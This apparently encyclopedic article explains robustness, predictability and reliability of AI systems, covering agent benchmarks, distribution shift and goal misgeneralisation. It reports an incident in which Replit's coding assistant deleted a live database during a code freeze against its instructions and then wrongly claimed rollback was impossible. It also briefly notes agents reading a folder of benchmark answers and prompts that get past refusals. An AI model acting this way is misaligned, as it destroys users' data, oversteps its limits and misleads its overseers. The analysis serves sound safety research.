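# Robustness and Predictability of AI Systems as Targets for Risk-Reduction Investment

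## What robustness and predictability mean

People look for robustness and predictability in an artificial intelligence (AI) system before they trust it with important work. A system is robust if it keeps working when conditions change, parts fail or someone attacks it. It is predictable if people can tell beforehand when it will work and when it will not. Governments and private funders pay for research on both, partly in the hope of reducing harm from AI systems.

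A failure on 18 July 2025 (AI Incident Database, *SaaStr*) involved both robustness and predictability. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's AI coding assistant. Fortune (2025), citing Lemkin's posts, reported that the assistant deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The project was under a code freeze, which barred changes to the running system, and the assistant had instructions not to proceed without human approval. After the deletion, it generated a message that incorrectly ruled out rolling the data back to its earlier state. Lemkin recovered the data by hand.

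Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate the development database from the live one, improve its rollback tools and add a mode in which the assistant can plan but cannot change the code. It is less clear why the assistant issued the commands. When Lemkin questioned it, it generated an account of having panicked at empty query results, but that account is weak evidence of the cause because it is only more output from the same system.

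### Neural networks, language models and agents

Most AI systems today are built with machine learning, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as computers learning patterns from data. The usual tool is a neural network, a long calculation with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train one, engineers feed it examples and measure how far its outputs are from the correct ones. They work out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, make those changes, and repeat the process many times.

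A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Further training makes it better at following instructions. An agent is a language model in a loop with tools such as a browser, a database or a code editor. The model writes a command, an ordinary program runs it, the result goes back to the model as new text, and the model writes the next command.

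This loop can run without any programmed rule such as "never delete data during a freeze". Such an instruction usually reaches the model as more text, which makes a deletion less likely but not impossible. Replit's separation of the databases works differently, because an agent with no access to the live database cannot delete it, whatever text the model produces.

### The main terms

Robustness is how well a system performs when inputs, surroundings or tools differ from normal. The difference may be natural variation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two customers who want the same flight. One asks for "Friday morning" and gets it, but the other asks for "Friday AM" and the agent books the wrong day. The difference can also be a fault, as when a search service times out and the agent treats the error message as proof that there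 was nothing to find.

An attacker can also design an input, called an adversarial input, to make the system fail. Attacks need separate treatment because attackers search for failures. A weakness that appears by chance once in a million inputs may never affect ordinary users, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. Rabanser and colleagues leave attacks out of their measurements, so a high robustness score on their scale is not evidence of security.

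Predictability is how well someone can tell in advance whether a system will give a correct and safe result. If a delivery robot fails to bring a parcel, an engineer may well be able to explain the failure afterwards. But *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which also gives a formal definition, emphasizes whether anyone could have foreseen the failure before the robot set out. Predictability doesn't require foreseeing the whole output. A company that asks a language model for a marketing speech wants something original, and needs to know only whether the speech will be usable and free of offensive content.

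Many systems can output a confidence score as a forecast of their own success. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its actual success rate, so that claims made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a coding agent whose bug warnings at 90% confidence are right only 55% of the time. If a team automatically blocked every change with a warning above 85% confidence, it would hold up dozens of sound changes.

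Discrimination is how well the scores separate the tasks a system gets right from those it gets wrong. It is measured as the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance. Scores can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. If an agent is right on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence on all of them, its calibration is perfect, but the scores don't help the user decide which answers to check. If it reports 99% on every success and 95% on every failure, it is badly overconfident, but the user can still send the lower-scoring answers to a human.

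A system is consistent if it gets the same result each time it runs the same task under the same conditions. An airline agent that approves three of five identical refund requests and refuses two is inconsistent, whatever the right answer is. Reliability includes consistency, robustness, predictability and limits on the harm from failures. Rabanser and colleagues measured reliability in 15 models and found that it had improved only slightly over two years of rising accuracy.

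### Two systems with the same accuracy

An insurer with 1,000 documents to digitise, 900 printed and 100 handwritten, could choose between two systems that each read 90% of them correctly. System A reads every printed document correctly and every handwritten one incorrectly. System B misreads 100 documents at random, both printed and handwritten.

Once the staff know that A fails on handwritten pages, they can type those up themselves and let A read the rest without error. If they spend the same amount of work checking 100 of B's pages at random, they catch about 10 of its errors and miss about 90. They bought the system to avoid going through every page, but they would have to check all 1,000 to be sure of catching every error.

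Rabanser and colleagues score robustness as accuracy under changed conditions divided by accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1. If print is the normal condition and handwriting is the change, A scores 0 (0% divided by 100%) and B scores 1 (90% divided by 90%). A is therefore predictable but fragile, while B is robust to this change but unpredictable. Research that improves one property does not necessarily improve the other.

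A has an advantage only if somebody discovers the pattern and the staff can spot handwriting before a page goes into the system. The printed pages are then A's validity envelope, the set of conditions in which people predict that a system will work well enough to use. If customers start writing notes in the margins of printed forms, the insurer will have to test the envelope again.

B may also be usable. If its errors are independent from one run to the next, the staff can run it twice and check only the pages where the two readings differ. They would check between 180 and 190 pages and miss about 10 errors at most. If B makes the same patternless errors on every run, a second run won't help the staff find them.

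*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* has a similar example with six self-driving systems, all with an average performance of 62.5%. One system's failures depend on how winding the road is, another's on how thick the fog is, and a simple formula can forecast either. Forecasting the failures of two others would require a far more complicated formula, if those failures follow a pattern at all. Rabanser and colleagues concede that such differences disappear at 100% accuracy, since a system that never fails is consistent and can truthfully report full confidence. They add that current agents are far from that level on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep writing harder tests as the models improve.

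### What aviation and nuclear power demand

Rabanser and colleagues surveyed safety standards in older industries where system failures kill people, and found the same requirements recurring. Flight-critical software must respond the same way to the same inputs. Equipment must degrade gracefully, losing some function under bad conditions instead of failing completely. Engineers must also know the ways it can fail. Analysts of nuclear plants, for example, list the ways a reactor can fail and estimate the probability of each.

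Aviation also sets numerical targets. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which provides guidance for makers of large aircraft, ties the acceptable frequency of a failure to its severity.

| Severity | Effect | Acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
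| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion or less |

A billion hours is roughly 114,000 years of continuous flight. The FAA also tells designers to assume that any single component will fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and to make sure that the failure is not catastrophic. Designers therefore add backups, which have to be independent. Two independent devices that each fail once in 100,000 hours will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours, but if a single flaw can disable both, they are much more likely to fail together. For this reason, the FAA counts failures with a common cause as one failure.

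US nuclear rules set a similar requirement for a reactor's protection system, the equipment that detects an accident and starts the safety machinery. The federal *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* require this system to "fail into a safe state", or another state that the designers can show is acceptable, if it loses power or is exposed to fire, steam or radiation. The system must also be separate enough from the plant's operating controls that a fault in those controls leaves the protection intact. Lemkin's project had no comparable barrier in July 2025, when an agent doing development work could delete live data.

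### Why a learned system fits these demands badly

All these methods start from a written description of what the system should do and where. In conventional engineering, reliability is the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that no part of this definition yet has a clear meaning for a language-model agent. Failure is hard to define when an agent can reach the right result by forbidden means. The range of tasks is open-ended because agents encounter web pages, tools and requests that nobody listed during design. Operating conditions also shift as the surrounding software and users change. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* states more bluntly that general-purpose AI has no specification to verify the system against.

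Even a narrow task can be impossible to specify in full. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of recognizing stop signs. A stop sign may be tilted, half hidden or made of lights, and a driver should ignore one that is on a shirt, on an open gate or upside down in a traffic officer's hand. Engineers train networks on examples because nobody can list every such case, which also means there is no complete list to check the trained network against.

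Neural networks are hard to inspect. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a network's behaviour comes from weights, not from instructions that a person wrote. The network has no separate modules that an engineer could examine one at a time, and a few lines of new code will not remove its errors. For complex aircraft software, the FAA relies heavily on finding mistakes in the requirements, design and code, but a trained network has little that corresponds to these. Independent backups are also harder to provide, because a second copy of the same network has the same weights and will tend to make errors on the same inputs.

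Rabanser and colleagues want to measure first and formalise later, just as software engineers counted defects for years before they had mathematical models of reliability. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that developers should instead learn to predict where a general-purpose system will succeed and use it only there, since nobody can verify it for every input.

### How the two properties became research goals

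In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed five practical problems that could lead to accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour from badly designed systems. One was robustness to distributional shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it meets in use. Their example was an office-cleaning robot whose habits would be dangerous on a factory floor. They worried most about "silent and unpredictable bad decisions", so the problem covered both robustness and predictability. They wanted the robot to recognise new surroundings and behave well in them.

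Amodei and colleagues chose a practical framing because much of the public debate on AI accidents had been about superintelligent machines, which they thought could make the discussion speculative and imprecise. In *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, Krakovna (2016) welcomed the list as relevant to both near-term and long-term safety. She was writing for the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with extreme risks from technology.

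"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (Hendrycks et al., 2021) treats robustness and predictability separately. It places rare events and attackers under robustness, and calibration under monitoring, because the people supervising a system need to know when to trust it and when to override it. The paper also argues for funding the work early, citing a report for the US Department of Defense which found that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development. That figure comes from older kinds of engineering, and nobody has shown that it holds for AI. The paper's other argument is that companies have reason to make products partly robust but little reason to prepare them for events outside past experience.

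In July 2025 the White House addressed robustness and predictability in *America's AI Action Plan*. According to the plan, archived as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), technologists often cannot explain why a frontier model, one of the most advanced of its time, produced a particular output. This makes the model's behaviour hard to predict, so it is hard to use in defence or wherever lives are at stake. The White House mainly wanted systems that the military and security agencies could use more fully, whereas Amodei and colleagues had wanted to prevent accidents. The plan recommended a Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency programme on adversarial robustness, interpretability (the study of how models work inside) and methods of controlling AI systems. It covered the science of measuring how well models perform under a separate heading, on evaluations.

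## Different results from the same system

A language model's answer can change from one run to the next even when the weights, instructions and tools stay the same. Anyone who wants to rely on an agent therefore needs to know how often it succeeds and whether it succeeds on the same tasks each time.

### Why the answers vary

A language model outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text, and an ordinary program then picks one, usually by a weighted random draw. If "refund" has a probability of 60% and "credit" has 40%, two identical requests can get different replies. Raising a setting called temperature makes the program pick unlikely words more often, and at a temperature of zero it always picks the most probable one.

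Some variation remains even at a temperature of zero, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to the way the hardware does arithmetic. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The order can change on a busy server because it processes users' requests in batches of varying size and splits the work among parallel calculations that do not always finish in the same sequence.

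The resulting differences are tiny and matter only when two words are almost equally probable. But each word becomes part of the input for the next, so one changed word can lead to a different paragraph. In an agent it can lead to a different search query, which returns different pages, and after that the two runs may have little in common.

### Success in one run and in every run

Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of completing a task on each run, and the runs are independent. Over eight runs, it is almost certain to succeed at least once, because the chance of eight failures is 0.1⁸, or one in 100 million. The chance that it succeeds all eight times is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Researchers write pass@k for the chance of at least one success in k runs and pass^k for the chance that all k runs succeed. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test eight attempts and keep one that works. Pass^k is more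 useful to an airline that has eight customers with the same request and wants to treat all of them correctly.

On a set of many tasks, pass^k depends on how the failures are spread. Over eight runs, an agent with a 90% chance of success on every task will complete about 43% of the tasks every time, while an agent that always completes nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth will complete 90% every time. The Working Prototype's newsletter post *build for reliability* gives early results from τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer-service agents. The best models completed fewer than half of its retail tasks in a single run, and fewer than a quarter in all eight runs. If they had had a 50% chance on every task, they would have completed about 0.4% in all eight. A result anywhere near a quarter means that the models completed some tasks almost every time.

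Rabanser and colleagues wanted a measure of consistency that does not simply reward accuracy. For each task, they compute (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs, and then average over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1 on it, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. A 90% success rate gives 0.64, and three successes in five runs give 0.04. With few runs, the score slightly overstates consistency on average, because results can agree by chance. An agent with a true 50% chance of success would average 0.2 over five runs and 0.33 over three, rather than 0.

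The study's preprint used a different formula for consistency, which gave 0 to every task with mixed results, even one with four successes out of five. Its figures are therefore too low, and the final version corrects them.

### Errors over many steps

If a task has 100 steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the task 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). To complete it 90% of the time, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

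This calculation assumes that any single error ruins the task, and that the chance of getting a step right stays at 99% as long as every earlier step went well. Both assumptions often fail for agents. Agents can notice a failed command and try again, which makes long tasks easier than the calculation implies. They can also get worse as a session goes on. In 2023 Microsoft limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot after long ones had become argumentative or emotional. A small inaccuracy in an agent's working notes may do no harm at first but mislead the agent many steps later.

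Multiplying probabilities can also give the wrong failure rate when several agents work together. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents that used the same model tended to fail together. Suppose one agent makes an error on 10% of tasks, and a second agent checking its work misses 10% of errors. If the failures are independent, only 1% of tasks end with an undetected error. If the checker is a copy of the first agent with the same blind spots, the share could be close to 10%. The paper also reports that in some hierarchies of agents, breaches of authorisation became more common as tasks passed through more layers of delegation, even though the agents completed more of the tasks.

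METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses time horizons to describe how task length affects a model's success. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Its 80% time horizon is the length it completes 80% of the time. If the risk of a fatal error were the same for every minute of work, the 80% horizon would be 32% of the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5). A model that completed half of eight-hour tasks would then complete 80% of tasks lasting about two and a half hours, and 99% of tasks lasting about seven minutes. If some tasks are much harder for the model than others of the same length, the 80% horizon will be an even smaller fraction of the 50% horizon.

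### Changes in wording, data and tools

Users rarely repeat a request word for word. A new wording changes the network's numerical input, and nothing in the network's design forces two sentences with the same meaning to produce the same result. To measure the effect, Rabanser and colleagues had an older model, GPT-4o, write five paraphrases of each task in the style of hurried users, with typos, fragments and abbreviations such as "pls". The paraphrases were meant to keep the task's meaning but sometimes changed its difficulty. In one published example, the original question is about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and a paraphrase names France and Paris, which the agent would otherwise have to work out.

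The researchers also changed the format of the data while keeping its content. In an airline database's responses, the field "flight_number" became "flightNumber", a departure time of 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM, and the whole record gained an extra layer of labels. An agent that understands the content should handle these changes, but one that relies on a familiar layout may not.

For the third test, a program intercepted tool calls with a probability of 0.2 and simulated a fault, most often a timeout, a server error or a refusal because of too many requests. In the published pseudocode, the program makes up to three attempts to recover before returning an error to the agent. These attempts succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so only about 2% of calls return an error to the agent. In a task with 20 calls, roughly one run in three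 would contain such an error.

### Results for 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues ran these tests on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, run code or read files, and people typically answer more than 90% of them correctly. In τ-bench, the agent talks to a simulated airline customer and changes bookings in a database, which must end up in the right state. The researchers kept 26 of its 50 airline tasks because another team had found errors in the other 24.

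The protocol was to run each task five times at temperature zero. Users cannot set the temperature for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, so these models ran on their default settings. Their scores may therefore reflect random sampling as well as numerical effects.

Four of the twelve metrics cover consistency, meaning whether the agent gets the same outcome, takes the same kinds of action, takes them in the same order and uses similar resources. Three cover robustness to new wording, new data formats and faults. Three measure predictability: calibration, discrimination and the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and result, subtracted from 1 so that higher is better. The last two, on safety, measure how often an agent breaks a rule and how severe the violations are. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness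 and predictability, but leaves out safety because an average could hide a rare disaster.

The study's dashboard, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, lists scores for every model. The table shows some of these scores, including those for two pairs of older and newer models. All scores except accuracy run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Robustness to wording | Calibration | Discrimination | Overall reliability |
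|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | τ-bench | 20.5% | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.5 | GAIA | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | τ-bench | 71.8% | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | τ-bench | 82.1% | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
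| Gemini 2.5 Pro | GAIA | 52.5% | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 76.2% | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

The τ-bench scores rest on few runs. The accuracy of 79.5% in Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* equals 62 successes out of 78, which fits three runs of each of the 26 tasks. Five runs of each would total 130, and no whole number of successes out of 130 gives that percentage. With three runs, a consistency of 0.829 means that GPT-5.5 had mixed results on five tasks. It must then have completed 18 or 19 tasks every time, and 23 or 24 at least once. By the same arithmetic, the consistency score in Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* means mixed results on six tasks, so the newer model's advantage in consistency is a single task.

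On GAIA, GPT-5.5 was much less consistent. Its use of resources such as money, time and model calls also varied a lot, with a score of 0.61 corresponding to a standard deviation of about half the average. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists scores across the 15 models of 0.71 to 0.90 for taking the same kinds of action but only 0.53 to 0.79 for taking them in the same order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of solving a task.

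**Robustness.** Faults and new data formats reduced accuracy only slightly. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 models kept at least 95% of their normal accuracy when tools failed, and all 15 kept at least 91% when formats changed. Rewording the instructions had a larger effect, and the most sensitive model lost about a third of its accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that models cope with technical failures but not with a rephrased request. However, the two tests were not equally severe, because every instruction was reworded but only about 2% of tool calls returned a fault. On τ-bench, most of the leading models lost little accuracy to rewording. The researchers suggest that a booking request leaves few valid actions, whereas a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can lead the agent to run a different search.

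After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Newer models were generally better calibrated, but their confidence scores did not always discriminate better between successes and failures. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Provider* page for Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro has better calibration but worse discrimination than Gemini 2.5 Pro on both benchmarks. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most accurate model on GAIA, at 79.2%, but its discrimination was 0.57, not far above chance.

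**Safety violations.** GPT-4o checked the records of each τ-bench run for violations such as wrong refunds, unauthorised changes and skipped identity checks. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, broke at least one rule in 64% of runs, according to Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. GPT-5.2 did so in 5% and GPT-5.5 in 6%. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low or moderate in severity, but GPT-5.5's averaged 0.6. At least one must have been severe, because a moderate violation counts as 0.5 and a severe one as 1.

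### Limits of the study

Two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and the researchers tested each with a single scaffold, the program that connects the model to its tools. Another scaffold could change the results. How the metrics were chosen and combined is partly subjective, and the safety scores depend on another language model's judgement. Running the agents at temperature zero may also make them look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

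Errors in a benchmark can make a model look unreliable. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that confidently gives the right answer counts as overconfident. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was 52.8% on the original 50 airline tasks and 71.8% on the 26 checked ones. Its predictability scores were 0.56 and 0.78, respectively.

GAIA had the opposite problem, because agents could find the answers. When the researchers audited their scaffold, they found that it gave agents access to a folder containing the correct answers. Agents also often went straight to websites with copies of the test. The researchers blocked access to both for the final version. They also fixed a fault that had made agents fail on every task with an Excel spreadsheet.

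### Does reliability lag behind capability?

According to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the newest models fit the study's overall finding that reliability has improved far less than accuracy. They were clearly more accurate than earlier models, but only slightly more reliable on τ-bench, and on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor.

Part of the gap arises because reliability had less room to improve. Averaged over both benchmarks, accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0% and reliability from 0.69 to 0.87, with Claude 3 Haiku lowest on both. The best reliability score closes 58% of the distance between Claude 3 Haiku's score and a perfect one, and the best accuracy closes 76%. Reliability still lags on this comparison, but by much less than in the raw numbers.

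Claude 3 Haiku scored so well partly because a model that fails a task in every run counts as fully consistent on that task. On τ-bench, it failed at least 16 of the 26 tasks in every run. It succeeded in every run on at most three tasks, compared with 18 or 19 for GPT-5.5. That is a large improvement for a customer who needs the right result on every attempt, yet outcome consistency rose only from 0.76 to 0.83. Whether reliability lags behind capability therefore depends on how reliability is defined. Success in every run has risen sharply with capability, but consistency adjusted for accuracy has changed little.

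Calibration is harder to separate from accuracy. If a model reports 95% confidence on every task, its calibration score is 0.25 when it is right 20% of the time and 0.85 when it is right 80% of the time. It would look much more predictable without being any better at identifying which tasks it is likely to get wrong. Some of the measured progress in predictability may therefore come from improved accuracy, which would make the separate progress in reliability even smaller than the scores suggest.

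Rabanser and colleagues defend separate work on reliability against the objection that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway. They reply that current agents are far from perfect accuracy, and that knowing where and why agents fail also helps developers make them more capable.

Greater capability could make separate work on consistency redundant for tasks that agents almost always complete, but not for tasks at the edge of their ability. An agent with 99% accuracy cannot have an outcome consistency below 0.96, however its failures are spread. At 80% accuracy, close to the best in the study, consistency could be anywhere from 0.36 to 1. People also tend to give more capable agents longer tasks, where small error rates add up.

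How much reliability an agent needs depends on whether someone checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants became popular despite their errors because programmers review the suggestions. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be useful in that role, but would be unacceptable for issuing refunds without review.

The newest model in the study, Gemini 3.5 Flash, came out in May 2026, and the team had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8 when it published the final results. Later models may well be more accurate, so the scores are better evidence of how accuracy and consistency relate than of how reliable the best current agents are.

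## Failure when conditions differ from training

Testers can choose in advance which rephrased requests and tool faults to try. A deployed system also has to work with new hospitals, cameras, websites and customers, and its accuracy in these new conditions can be far below what its developers measured.

### Why a good test score may not carry over

Training data can be treated as draws from a probability distribution, P, over inputs and their correct answers. Training lowers a network's average error on examples from P. Developers then test the network on held-out examples, which also come from P, so a low test error is good evidence that the network will perform well on future inputs from P. Under distribution shift, the inputs the network receives in use come from a different distribution, Q.

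Low error on P guarantees low error on Q only if P and Q are close. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual form of this guarantee, which is that a model's accuracies on P and Q differ by at most d(P, Q), a distance between the distributions. One such distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event. Suppose half the scans at a new hospital come from a type of machine that never appears in P. A scan from that type of machine has probability 0 under P and 0.5 under Q, so the distance is at least 0.5. If a system has 95% accuracy on P, the highest accuracy the formula can guarantee on Q is therefore 45%. The actual accuracy may be much higher, but developers rarely have enough data from Q to find out beforehand.

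Training can also favour a rule that works only on P. For example, a classifier might learn to tell cows from camels using photographs in which 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. Suppose the animal's outline, as far as the network can make it out, gives the right answer 85% of the time, and the two cues fail independently. The background is right and the outline wrong in 14.25% of photographs (0.95 × 0.15), while the reverse happens in 4.25% (0.05 × 0.85). The network therefore makes the fewest errors on P if it uses only the background. In a zoo, where the background is unrelated to the species, its accuracy falls from 95% to 50%. A network that used the outline would have stayed at 85%, but it would have scored lower in tests on P.

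*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a simulation of this kind, with colour as the misleading cue. A model trained in the ordinary way was about 99% accurate when colour matched the right answer 98% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 14% when the researchers reversed the link between colour and answer. A rule based on shape stayed near 85% in both cases.

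### Shortcuts in the data

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that works on the training data and on test data from the same source, but fails elsewhere. One of its examples is a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. The classifier had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance from a metal token visible on it, and could make a reasonably good guess from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

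Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem, because cows will usually be on grass in the next million photographs too. Larger models don't necessarily solve it either. *OODBench* (2026) tested ten models that answer questions about images. All of them did much worse on its hardest unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, and some scored below the 50% expected from guessing.

Language models also learn shortcuts from text. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that they use a sentence's grammatical structure as a cue to its topic, and that people can exploit this to get around the models' refusals of harmful requests. The study did not cover reasoning models.

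### Many models that fit the same data

In the cow and camel example, the better rule is less accurate than the worse one on the training data. Sometimes both rules fit the training data equally well. Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners, so shape and position both gave the right answer. The network learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved.

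In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that have equally good test scores but behave differently elsewhere. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. On ordinary test images the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and their scores on ordinary images gave little indication of which copies would do best on the pixelated ones.

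The same happened with a system that looks for diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. Two versions that differed only in their random seed had nearly identical calibration on the four types of camera in the training data, but clearly different calibration on a fifth. A developer who retrains a system by the same procedure therefore can't assume that the new version will fail under the same conditions as the old one.

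### Goals that matched only in training

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on the video game CoinRun, where it had to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers afterwards put it in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

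This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in new conditions but acts as if it were pursuing a different reward from the intended one. In another game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened and needed one key per chest. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent routinely gathered all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

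Langosco and colleagues think competently pursuing the wrong goal may be more dangerous than plain incompetence, because a capable agent can do more damage. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that the usual improvements could make matters worse, because an agent that predicts the effects of its actions more accurately will also plan more effectively towards the wrong goal.

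The CoinRun agent's training score does not reveal that it ignores coins, but such behaviour may be partly predictable from an agent's training history. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, most of them on one target and then on another. They then tested every agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs. A single score per object predicted which of the two an agent would reach first more often, with about 90% accuracy on pairs not used to fit the scores. Agents mostly generalised by shape rather than colour, and a preference from the first stage of training persisted through the second. These are toy mazes, but language models also go through several stages of training, some meant to shape their values.

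### Broader data and worst-group training

The most direct remedy is to break the misleading link in the training data. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. Wide variation in the levels' layout and difficulty had not helped, so developers need to know which feature to vary. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tries to automate this choice by training on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. This worked better than random variation, though not in every case.

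Worst-group training gives more weight to the groups with the highest error instead of minimizing the average error. The cow and camel photographs fall into four groups, one for each combination of animal and background. The background rule is right on every cow on grass but wrong on every cow on sand, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%. The outline rule scores 85% on all four groups, so worst-group training would favor it. The method needs group labels and at least some photographs of cows on sand.

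Both ideas are among many methods for domain generalisation, in which a model trains on data from several sources and has to work on a source it has never seen. By 2020 many papers had reported gains from such methods. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with eight alternatives on seven image datasets, training 45,900 networks under equal conditions. When the researchers chose settings using data from the training sources, ordinary training averaged 67.0% on the unseen sources, worst-group training 65.5% and the best method 67.2%. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average, whichever way they chose the settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute the strong performance of ordinary training partly to a larger network, careful tuning and random changes to the training images, such as crops and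 colour shifts.

Each alternative relies on a different assumption about what stays the same between sources, so the result doesn't show that the alternatives are useless. They can help a lot when developers know something about the new conditions. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) describes a method that uses a few unlabelled images from the target conditions. On Waterbirds, a test with misleading backgrounds, it improved accuracy by 38.9% over ordinary training, while some rival methods did worse than ordinary training.

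### Does familiar accuracy predict shifted accuracy?

Miller and colleagues found a more regular pattern than the theoretical guarantee implies. They trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. After they rescaled the axes in a standard way, the points lay close to a straight line for many shifts, including new versions of well-known image tests and satellite photographs from later years. Accuracy usually fell, but by a predictable amount, and models that did better on familiar data also did better after the shift.

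The main exception was tumour detection in tissue samples, where models with 95% accuracy on familiar data scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% at a new hospital. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) later showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can even reverse the relationship, so that models with better scores on familiar data do worse after the shift.

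These trends are compatible with the differences between the 50 copies of ResNet-50, because a line fitted to models ranging from poor to excellent can be very accurate overall but give little help in choosing between two models with almost equal scores.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

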